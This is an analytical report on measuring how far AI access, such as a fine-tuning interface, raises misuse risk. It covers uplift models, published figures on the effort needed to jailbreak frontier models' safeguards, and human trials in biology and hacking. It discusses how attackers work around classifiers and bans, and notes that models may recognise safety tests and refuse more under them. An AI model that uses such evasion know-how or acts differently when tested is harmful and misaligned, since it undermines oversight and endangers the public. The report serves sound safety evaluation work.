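In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI asks whether the model reduces the "expertise, time, cost, or operational effort" that an attack needs. Attackers can trade some of these for others, for example by spending money to hire an expert or time to learn the skills themselves. Measuring them separately is still useful because different attackers lack different resources.

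Working time is the easiest to measure. Evaluators can time people on the same task with and without the affordance, and they should record both hours of work and calendar time. A 40-hour job takes a full-time attacker a week, but someone with four free hours a week needs ten weeks. An overnight fine-tuning run adds calendar time but hardly any work. The time savings from AI can be large. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) estimates that AI agents might cut the time needed to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from weeks to days, although the models of the time still struggled to do the whole job alone.

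Attackers spend money on subscriptions, computing, stolen accounts and materials. The useful figure is the cost per success, which includes the money spent on failures. If ten attempts cost $30 each and two succeed, each success costs $150. The security company Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, estimated that solving a hacking task with Astra cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. If a solution cost $300 with the older model and $100 with the newer one, an attacker with $200 could afford one only with the newer model. That saving came from a better model, but a developer could also lower the cost by giving researchers free computing credits.

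Expertise is harder to quantify. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks separates knowledge of hacking from skill with language models, as Zhang's taxonomy does. The scale also gives a lower score to a jailbreak that produces many wrong answers, because the attacker then needs expert judgement to pick out the right ones. Evaluators could give a task to groups with different backgrounds and find the least experienced group that succeeds at a useful rate. They could also estimate the price of hiring the missing expert or the time needed to learn the skill. A fine-tuning interface requires skill with models at the start and much less afterwards. One capable person could train the model not to refuse, and an accomplice who knows nothing about training could then question it in plain language.

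The risk of detection matters because a ban or police intervention can end an attack early. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to convert bans into time. In the main test, the developer tells testers who attack the safeguards when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their recorded time instead of banning them. A second group of testers estimates the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that testers can't use. This works for an attacker who can return under another name, but it doesn't work for arrest, which can't be represented as added time. The fear of arrest may also stop some people from starting.

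### From working time to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation an uplift model. It starts with two quantities that experts estimate: *a*, the expected number of attempts per year, and *D*, the expected damage per success. (The letter *a* here is a number of attempts, whereas in U(a | S) it stood for an affordance.)

The experts then estimate how long attackers would keep trying. Some would give up after three weeks and others after a year. The function f_T(t) describes how these times are distributed across attempts. Clymer and colleagues call it "willingness to pay", although it measures time rather than money.

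Next comes the time-cost curve p(t), the chance that an attacker who invests time t succeeds. The developer needs one curve for a world without the AI assistant, p_none, and another for an assistant without safeguards, p_pre. The second draws on tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. Expected harm per year is then:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral, taken over all times from zero upwards, is the average chance of success across attackers who spend different amounts of time. If half of them spend three weeks and have a 2% chance, and the other half spend ten weeks and have a 6% chance, the average is 4%. With 20 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, expected harm is 20 × $10 million × 0.04, or $8 million a year.

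The uplift of the guarded assistant is the harm with it minus the harm with no assistant:

U = R_post − R_none

The paper's formula for R_none mistakenly uses p_pre, the curve for the assistant without safeguards, where the definitions require p_none. As printed, the formula would subtract the harm caused with an unguarded assistant, so the uplift of the guarded one could never be above zero.

R_post needs its own curve, p_post, which allows for the time attackers lose to the safeguards. Q is the number of harmful requests that an attacker would get through per week with an unguarded assistant, so r requests take r/Q weeks. E(r) is the total extra time needed to evade the safeguards for those r requests. The two curves are linked by:

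p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who has received r answers is equally likely to succeed with or without safeguards, but safeguards delay that point by E(r). At 10 requests a week, 40 requests take four weeks (r/Q). If evading the safeguards adds three weeks, the attacker has the same chance of success after seven weeks as they would have had after four without them.

The developer estimates E(r) by asking testers to extract answers to a set of harmful requests and recording how many they get and how long it takes. Graders score each answer from 0 for useless to 1 for as helpful as the unguarded model's answer. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are better at this than a novice, and they let the testers start with the easiest requests. Both choices make E(r) smaller than it would be for a real novice, so the method tends to overestimate the risk.

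E(r) is a random variable, because some people find a working attack on the first day and others search for months. Using its average can give the wrong answer, as the example below shows.

### Applying the model to one affordance

To estimate the uplift of a single affordance, the developer can replace the two scenarios with the same arrangement with and without it:

added harm = aD ∫ [p_with(t) − p_without(t)] f_T(t) dt

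Suppose, as before, that there are 20 attempts a year and each success does $10 million of damage. Suppose also that an attacker has a 5% chance of success once they have all 40 answers, and no chance until then. The table gives an invented distribution of patience for 100 typical attackers.

| Weeks needed for all 40 answers | Attackers still trying, out of 100 | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
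| 2 or fewer | 100 | $10 million |
| 4 | 50 | $5 million |
| 5 | 38 | $3.8 million |
| 6 | 30 | $3 million |
| 7 | 20 | $2 million |
| 10 | 10 | $1 million |

With the safeguards in place, the job takes seven weeks and expected harm is $2 million a year. An affordance that removes them shortens the job to four weeks and raises expected harm to $5 million a year, an uplift of $3 million. All of the uplift comes from the 30 attackers who would otherwise have quit between week four and week seven. The 20 most patient attackers would have succeeded just as often without the affordance, and the other 50 quit before week four either way.

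Saving an attacker three weeks can therefore add very different amounts of harm. If the job took ten weeks and the affordance cut it to seven, the harm would rise by only $1 million, because few attackers quit between weeks seven and ten. The result depends heavily on f_T, which is probably the least certain input. Clymer and colleagues leave it to expert judgement and describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Developers could at least compare the experts' guesses with how long banned users kept trying.

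The fine-tuning interface would probably save less than the full three weeks, because the attacker first has to assemble training examples. If this takes a week, the attacker succeeds in week five and the uplift is $1.8 million. The uplift would be smaller still if an open-weight model could supply equally good answers in six weeks. The harm without the interface would then already be $3 million, and the interface would add $0.8 million.

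If half the attackers can buy a working jailbreak on the first day and the rest need six weeks to find one, the average evasion time is still three weeks, but half would need until week four to finish and the others until week ten. On average, 30 in 100 attackers would persist long enough to finish, instead of 20. Expected harm with safeguards would be $3 million, so removing them would add $2 million instead of $3 million. A developer that used only the average time would underestimate the harm it already allows and overestimate the harm added by removing safeguards.

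Detection can cancel part of the uplift from saving time. Suppose an affordance cuts an attack from seven weeks to four, but the developer catches and permanently bans 20% of the remaining attackers each week. Only 41% would last four weeks. If nobody gets caught on the slower route, the 20 most patient attackers would do better to stay on it. Of the 30 who would otherwise have quit, about 12 would finish with the affordance, so the uplift falls from $3 million to about $1.2 million. An expiry date has a similar effect. A stolen login that stops working after three weeks is of little use to a thief who needs four, unless the thief can copy something useful before then.

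### Harms that need only a few requests

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation. They accept that some are false but argue that a developer can make each one conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is much easier when an attack takes months of questions than when it takes an afternoon.

| Assumption | If a few requests are enough |
|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks of work | Fails |
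| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | Probably fails, since cheap attempts attract more people |
| Each attempt is independent | Often fails, since many people can use one shared jailbreak before the developer fixes it |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | Fails if the AI does skilled work that the attacker could not do |
| Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | Fails if they can switch to whichever request gets through |
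| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | Fails if they can keep retrying or repeat the attack on many targets |

The first assumption fits biology better than hacking. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with problems at many stages, so it worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of defence. OpenAI makes a similar argument about hacking in its system card for the earlier GPT-5.6, writing that severe harm "requires a chain of successful steps", with barriers throughout the chain.

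An AI agent can now carry out much of a cyberattack from a single instruction. According to UK AISI, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working exploit within 12 hours. The exploit only gave more control to someone who already had access to the machine, so it was not a complete attack. Still, a calculation that counts only attempts lasting more than two weeks would leave out an attack that used the model this way.

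An imperfect safeguard also gives much more protection against an attacker who needs many successes than against one who needs a single success. Suppose each try has an independent 5% chance of getting through, and the developer bans an account after 50 suspicious requests. An attacker who needs one answer makes 20 tries on average and has a 92% chance of getting it before the ban. An attacker who needs 40 separate answers makes 800 tries on average, which would use up 16 accounts. Clymer and colleagues say that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave open the problem of attacks that unfold too fast for the developer to respond.

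Some of the assumptions can also fail for longer attacks. If news of an easier route attracts more people, *a* rises as well. In the example, going from 20 to 30 attempts a year would raise the harm with the affordance from $5 million to $7.5 million and the uplift from $3 million to $5.5 million. Independence matters less for the average, because expected harms add up whether or not the attempts are independent, but it greatly affects the chance of several successful attacks in the same month.

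The fourth assumption is stricter than the equations need. *p(t)* can end at a higher level with the assistant than without it, which would represent better work as well as faster work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* measures such a change directly by dividing the chance of a successful attack with AI by the chance without it. The equations do hold the number of attempts, the damage per success and the attackers' patience fixed. A developer that expects an affordance to change any of these must give that quantity separate values with and without the affordance.

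Safeguards can also lead attackers to change their plans instead of spending longer on the same ones. They might put 30 of the 40 questions to an open-weight model and use the closed model only for the other 10. If evasion time is proportional to the number of requests and the open model is equally quick, the safeguards then add about five days instead of three weeks, so a fine-tuning interface would save less time. Some safeguards don't force a retry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 explains that when its classifiers detect a cybersecurity task, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. An attacker might accept the weaker answer and carry on, and E(r) does not represent that loss of quality.

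The sixth assumption matters when the affordance is a higher limit on usage. If attackers could use 40 answers a week instead of 10, the requests would take one week, and with three weeks of evasion the whole job would take four. Raising the limit would then add $3 million a year in expected harm, as much as removing the safeguards. Doing both would cut the job to one week, and every attacker in the table would finish. Expected harm would rise from $2 million to $10 million a year, an increase of $8 million, which is $2 million more than the sum of the two separate effects.

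### How much effort safeguards have withstood

Several organisations have published figures that could help to estimate E(r). UK AISI found that the expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse differed about fortyfold between two leading models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the institute's Xander Davies, compares different kinds of request to the same model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a figure for a newer OpenAI model. FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, measures effort in dollars in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). SC Media reported the results of a public competition to break Claude Fable 5's safeguards.

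| Source | Model | Kind of request | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Earlier of two leading models, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes of expert time |
| UK AISI | Later of the two | Biological | More than 7 hours of expert time |
| *State of Jailbreaks* | One model, not named | Biological | About 5 hours |
| *State of Jailbreaks* | The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
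| The Star | OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, May 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours |
| FAR.AI | Grok 4.5, July 2026 | All domains tested | $58 |
| FAR.AI | Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026 | Reliable jailbreak | Less than $300 |
| FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | All domains tested | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |
| SC Media | Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Public competition | No universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours; two that worked for a single task |

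A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so the attacker does most of the work only once, which makes an important difference to E(r). A seven-hour search takes less than a working day, and few people who have planned for several weeks would quit over one more day. If each of the 40 requests needed its own seven-hour search, the total would be 280 hours, or seven full working weeks.

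The hours in the table are mostly for experts. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours for a similar attack, but a novice would have to take about 17 times as long to reach the three weeks in the invented example. The institute also cautions that getting a model to comply doesn't show that its answers are accurate or that a novice could use them.

Testers sometimes have help that attackers lack. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors so that the testers could find weaknesses more efficiently. This help was meant to make attacks easier and did not change the model being attacked. Such tests will usually underestimate the time, money and skill an outsider would need, although their estimates may be about right for someone who steals a tester's login.

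A search that finds no jailbreak gives only a lower limit on the time needed to find one. If people with the competitors' skill would find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, 1,000 hours of searching without success suggests, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least about 330 hours on average. That is more than eight working weeks for one person, but 100 people searching at once could put in the same effort in a few hours each, and anyone who found a jailbreak could share it with the rest. FAR.AI's $14,000 is also a lower limit, and it is less than half of the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow their novice.

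The dollar figures measure the cost of finding an attack with FAR.AI's own tools, and FAR.AI warns that they are not market prices. They assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise in jailbreaking increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A model that an attacker can jailbreak for $58 also belongs in the baseline for other companies' estimates.

The resources developers use in testing are even harder to convert into an estimate of what an attacker would need, because a company that wants to find as many weaknesses as possible keeps searching after the first success, while an attacker can stop. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. For Astra, OpenAI put one part of its automated testing at 200,000 hours, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. That testing found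 new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them.

None of these figures comes from comparing the same attackers on the same model with and without a fine-tuning interface. UK AISI says only that fine-tuning and other permissive forms of access may introduce weaknesses that are hard to fix. To estimate the time saved for our researcher's request, the developer would have to run that comparison itself and count the hours spent both preparing training data and asking questions.

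## Measuring differences in success rates

To measure how much more often an attack succeeds with the fine-tuning interface, the developer could give the interface to one group of volunteers, withhold it from another, and compare their success rates. Nobody seems to have published such a trial. The closest available evidence comes from several research groups that compared people who had language models with people who had only the internet. Turning those results into a risk estimate takes some care.

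### Three ways to compare two success rates

Suppose 100 people attempt a task without some affordance and 5 succeed, while another 100 attempt it with the affordance and 10 succeed. Statisticians have three common ways to compare the groups. They use "risk" to mean the probability of any outcome, even a success.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 10% − 5% | 5 percentage points |
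| Risk ratio | 10% ÷ 5% | 2 |
| Odds ratio | (10 ÷ 90) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) | 2.11 |

The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, as it is here, but the two can differ greatly when success is common. If an affordance raised the success rate from 50% to 75%, the risk ratio would be 1.5 and the odds ratio 3, and someone who mistook the odds ratio for the risk ratio would think the success rate had tripled.

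An estimate of misuse risk needs the risk difference, or difference in success rates, because the added harm is proportional to it. With 20 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% adds $10 million of damage a year. A rise from 1% to 2% has the same risk ratio but adds only $2 million.

Ratios are still useful when a trial's volunteers start from a different success rate than the actor in the estimate. An analyst may find it more believable that a tool doubles everyone's chances than that it adds 5 percentage points to them. The analyst can then multiply the actor's baseline success rate by the ratio and subtract the baseline from the result. This assumes that the trial's ratio also applies to the actor, which readers can check only if the trial reports the success rate in each group.

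### Trials in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) describes the largest public trial of novices in a biology laboratory. The research organisation Active Site brought 153 volunteers with little laboratory experience into a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half had the internet with all language models blocked. The other half had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

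The main outcome was whether a person completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk difference is −1.4 percentage points and the risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A standard calculation from the same counts gives a range of about −10 to +7 points for the risk difference. In the example with 20 attempts a year, 7 points would mean $14 million a year in added risk, so the trial is far from showing that the models add none.

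Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This risk ratio would mean a rise from 5% to about 7% on a hard task and from 50% to 71% on an easier one. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), which would add about 2 points to the internet group's 6.6% (range −2 to +9). The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

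People with model access got further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Some of them might have finished the whole sequence with a few more weeks. A fixed-length trial gives only one point on the time-cost curve, and an attacker may keep trying for longer than a volunteer would.

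The volunteers may also have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture to one. But heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some laboratory skills better by watching a demonstration than by reading.

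In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND offered another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), based on the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Before assembling DNA, each volunteer had to pick the right pieces from a list, a task done on a computer rather than by hand in the lab. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the group with models requested the right pieces but only 12 went on to make the right DNA, which looked like a failure of practical skill.

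Many of the 56, however, had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 people (including four whom the original analysis had already counted as wrong) used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the bench. Since 12 of them did, the success rate at the hands-on step could be as high as 41%, about twice the rate from the original count. The models had often given incorrect advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

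This weakens the trial as evidence that a lack of practical skill holds novices back. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right pieces and method, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have made the DNA instead of 12. The true figure would probably have been lower, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. DNA assembly was also only one of the three core tasks. Finding out how large the difference would be today would require running the trial again with current models.

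A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States shows that the result can depend heavily on the number of attempts. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it succeeded, a difference of 40 percentage points. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, a difference of 20 points. With groups this small, the ChatGPT group would lead by two or more people on the first attempt about a quarter of the time by chance, even if ChatGPT made no difference. Experts also gave hints to people who got stuck, so the success rates are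 probably higher than they would be for people working alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that trials of this kind should concentrate on describing how people use AI, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure for a formal statistical test to make sense. When they tried an earlier setup with video and voice, ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment did not have. A developer could learn from such details which kinds of answer matter most to a novice. But a developer deciding whether to grant access needs to know how much risk it would be accepting, and it cannot work that out from a description of how people work.

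### Trials at a computer

Trials of written and computing tasks have found larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes one such trial, on which the data company Scale AI worked with SecureBio. The volunteers attempted eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without language models. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long coding task each, either with models or without.

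Accuracy rose from about 5% without the models to just over 17% with them, a risk difference of about 12 points and a risk ratio of about 3.4. In the paper's summary, Zhang and colleagues say that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate. They label the interval around this number (2.63 to 6.87) as an odds-ratio interval, and the number matches these accuracies only as an odds ratio. Multiplying odds of 5 to 95 by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%, whereas multiplying 5% by 4.16 gives about 21%. Chan and colleagues repeat the figure in their review as if it were a ratio of accuracies. The two readings differ by only 3 points at a baseline of 5%, but at a baseline of 20%, an odds ratio of 4.16 means a rise to 51%, while a risk ratio of 4.16 would mean a rise to 83%.

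The models made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, a virology design task in which people without models scored 58% on average and people with them scored 53%. Everyone had received the published paper that describes the method, and Zhang and colleagues think this made the task a test of reading rather than of searching for information. If so, part of the gain on the other tasks may have come from models helping people find the right source, which a good alternative tool could also do. The result does not settle this, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

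In the trial, 89.6% of participants with models gave "no indication of difficulty" in getting past the safeguards, a figure that has been widely quoted. Zhang and colleagues used language models to classify what participants had written, so the figure counts people who did not mention a problem. Some of them may have been refused without writing about it, and others may have asked only questions that the safeguards were not meant to block. The small number of complaints is still a bad sign for the safeguards. But to measure how much the safeguards reduced success, the trial would have needed a third group using the same models without safeguards.

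Amazon ran a much larger trial before releasing one of its models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 527 people with a little relevant education wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had a search engine, and another had the model from the start. A third group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts graded all the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

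Gupta and colleagues had decided beforehand to count uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the grading scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who revised an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards for that field, and the model no longer exceeded the limits when retested.

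Setting the rule in advance stops a company from choosing a convenient one after seeing the results. But this rule would count a model as adding no material uplift even if it greatly helped people who started from scratch, as long as it did nothing for people with a finished plan. In at least one field, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. The second comparison is also hard to interpret. No group revised its plans on the second day without the model, so some of any improvement may have come from the extra day's work. And a higher grade for a plan that nobody will carry out is weak evidence of a higher chance of success.

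Gupta and colleagues describe a RAND study that randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model. The study found no significant difference, but it used models from the summer of 2023.

### The comparison that is missing

Each of these trials compares people who have little or no AI with people who have one or more whole models, but our developer faces a different question.

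| Trial | What the control group had | What the other group had |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Internet with language models blocked | The same internet plus leading models from three companies, classifiers off |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Internet without AI | Internet plus ChatGPT o1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Internet without AI search answers | Internet plus several leading models, safeguards on |
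| Gupta and colleagues | A search engine | One unreleased Amazon model |

The difference in success therefore measures the combined effect of everything participants were given, relative to a pre-AI baseline. A fine-tuning interface might add almost nothing to a model that helped people greatly in such a trial, or add a lot to one for which the trial found no effect. The volunteers in Active Site's laboratory could hardly have used a fine-tuning interface, but someone able to train a model on good laboratory data might have corrected the mistakes that held the volunteers back.

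A trial of the interface itself would need groups that differ only in whether they have it, and the alternatives would have to include the best open-weight model. Four groups would be enough. The success rates below are invented, and some are repeated from earlier examples.

| | Without the interface | With the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Internet and filtered queries | 7% | 11% |
| Internet, filtered queries and the best open model | 11.5% | 12% |

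The interface adds 4 points in the top row, for people who don't know about the open model or can't run it, and half a point in the bottom row, for people who know about it and can run it. The bottom row matches U(a | S) for a well-informed attacker, and a developer who can run only two groups should choose the two in that row. Both groups have the open model, so comparing them would also capture any danger from combining it with the interface.

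To be worth running, such a trial would need volunteers who resemble the actor in the estimate, which for a fine-tuning interface means people who know how to train a model. Every group should also get the same amount of instruction in its own tools, so that a lack of training doesn't lower the baseline success rate. The developer should keep its monitoring on and ban the volunteers it catches, because the affordance includes the terms on which the developer offers it.

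The test needs a harmless task that the model resists helping with. A developer could train a copy of the model to refuse questions about a subject such as brewing, and then measure how much of the model's knowledge of that subject the volunteers recover. Classifiers built to spot weapons questions would not flag questions about brewing, so the developer would also need to build a brewing classifier.

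Recruiting a control group to work without AI is becoming difficult. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem while measuring how much AI speeds up programmers. Its first study, in early 2025, found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In a second study, begun in August 2025, 57 developers submitted more than 800 of their own tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Other developers declined to take part, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

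The people and tasks that AI helps most were therefore the most likely to be missing. Among developers who had been in the first study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speed-up and thought the true effect was probably larger. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven some people away. A misuse trial would have the same bias if the volunteers who rely most on AI refused to join the control group or gave up early. This bias seems to have mattered little in Active Site's trial. Only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI now and then for study help, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. But the trial took place in the summer of 2025, when fewer people were used to working with AI.

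One alternative METR proposed was to give everyone the same fixed task, which it tried in a pilot later in the year. The pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave people eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning program run faster. The organisers randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

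This design would transfer well to a single affordance. Both groups could use the same model, and only one would have the fine-tuning interface. Participants would not have to work without AI and could not hold back tasks. METR also measured how quickly people reached a given result, which is the measurement needed for the time-cost curve. To convert a speed-up into a rise in success, the developer would still need an estimate of how long attackers persist.

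### How many people a trial needs

Attacks rarely succeed, and the difference that one affordance makes may be small, so a trial could need a very large number of people. Researchers usually ask for 5% significance and 80% power. The first means that a trial has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The second means that it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a stated size if there is one. For two groups of equal size, with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people in each group is roughly:

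n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 comes from the two standards, and stricter standards would make it larger.

| Success without | Success with | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | About 100 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 7% | 11% | About 800 |
| 5% | 6% | About 8,150 |
| 11.5% | 12% | About 65,000 |

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people. The last row is the comparison needed for the well-informed attacker in the four-group trial, and no developer will run it with human volunteers.

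Hong and colleagues planned their trial carefully but still had too few people. From pilot work, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. But only about 6% of each group succeeded, so the trial had just a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which is equivalent to models raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

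Long trials are also expensive. Active Site's sessions add up to 156 hours per person. At the $50 hourly rate in METR's second study, wages for two groups of 430 people would total about $6.7 million. A trial large enough to distinguish a 5% success rate from a 6% one would cost about $127 million in wages.

Researchers can learn more from each volunteer by recording progress as well as final success. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into separate parts and letting people attempt a later part even if they failed an earlier one. This shows where help matters and produces results from people who would otherwise count only as failures. It also requires an extra assumption about how progress on the parts relates to success on the whole. In Active Site's trial, the group that led at nearly every step did not have more people finish.

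Better statistics can also reduce the number of participants a trial needs. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) proposes asking a language model to predict each participant's result, then using the prediction to remove some of the random variation between people. In one setting of a case study on predicting how often scientific papers would be cited, this improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more participants. With the same gain, a misuse trial that needed 430 people per group would need about 290, and one that needed 8,150 would need about 5,400. It is unclear whether a model could predict who will succeed at a laboratory task. Hong and colleagues found that neither prior biology experience nor prior experience with language models changed how much the models helped with cell culture.

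Raman and colleagues recommend that developers judge a trial by the upper end of its confidence interval, which doesn't require proving that a difference exists. If each group has 430 people and 5% succeed in both, the 95% interval for the risk difference runs from about −3 to +3 percentage points. With 75 people per group, it runs from about −7 to +7. A developer that can tolerate an uplift of 3 points could accept the result from the larger trial but not the smaller one.

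These intervals cover only random variation among people like the volunteers doing tasks like those in the trial. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of METR's first programming study, assumes that the effect of AI varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, repeat trials could find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI. Reducing this uncertainty requires several trials with different people and tasks, rather than more volunteers in one trial.

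### What automated tests can replace

An automated benchmark gives a task directly to a model, and software marks the result. A developer can repeat it thousands of times a day, so it can run the 8,150 attempts per group that would be infeasible with people. This may be the better test for an attack that an AI agent carries out mostly by itself, as in some kinds of hacking. The developer could run the same agent with the guarded model, the fine-tuned model and the best open model and compare how often each one completes the task. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss partly followed this pattern. However, thousands of runs on the same ten tasks give a precise answer only for those ten tasks, so the developer also needs many different tasks.

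A model's score can overestimate or underestimate how well a person using the model will do. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models alone scored 49% and 61% on two sets of questions, while novices using models scored 25% and 42%. The novices apparently failed to get, or failed to trust, the best answers. On another set, the novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Active Site chose its models because they did well on biology benchmarks, but they produced no significant gain in the laboratory.

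Benchmarks can also reward work that would fail in practice. One entry in METR's *Notes* reports that the maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the code changes that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests. OpenAI warns that biology benchmarks built around charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data to address this. Such tasks should better measure whether a model's advice is right, but they don't test whether a beginner could follow it.

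Replacing human graders with AI makes tests cheaper but adds another source of error. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that decided whether a client would accept a model's work. The researchers tuned it on older models until its acceptance rate matched the human rate of 3.3%, but it then accepted far too much of the work of two newer models. A developer that tuned a judge on its ordinary model and then used it on a fine-tuned one could get the same kind of error and report it as uplift.

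Such errors may not cancel out when a developer compares two groups, because the ratio of real success to benchmark score may well differ between them. If people always achieved half of what the model scored, a difference of 10 points on the benchmark would mean 5 points in reality, and the developer would only need to find the ratio once. But fine-tuning on questions that resemble the test can raise the score without making the model more useful. Refusals may also distort the comparison. According to METR, recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their alignment from tests of their abilities. A model that recognises a test of its safeguards might refuse more often than it would for a real attacker, which would make the baseline look safer than it is and the interface look more dangerous than it is.

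Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. Researchers would run a large trial with people, find the steps at which AI made a difference, and turn those steps into a benchmark for every later model. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues shows how this could work. They found a step where wrong advice had stopped many people and where newer models do better.

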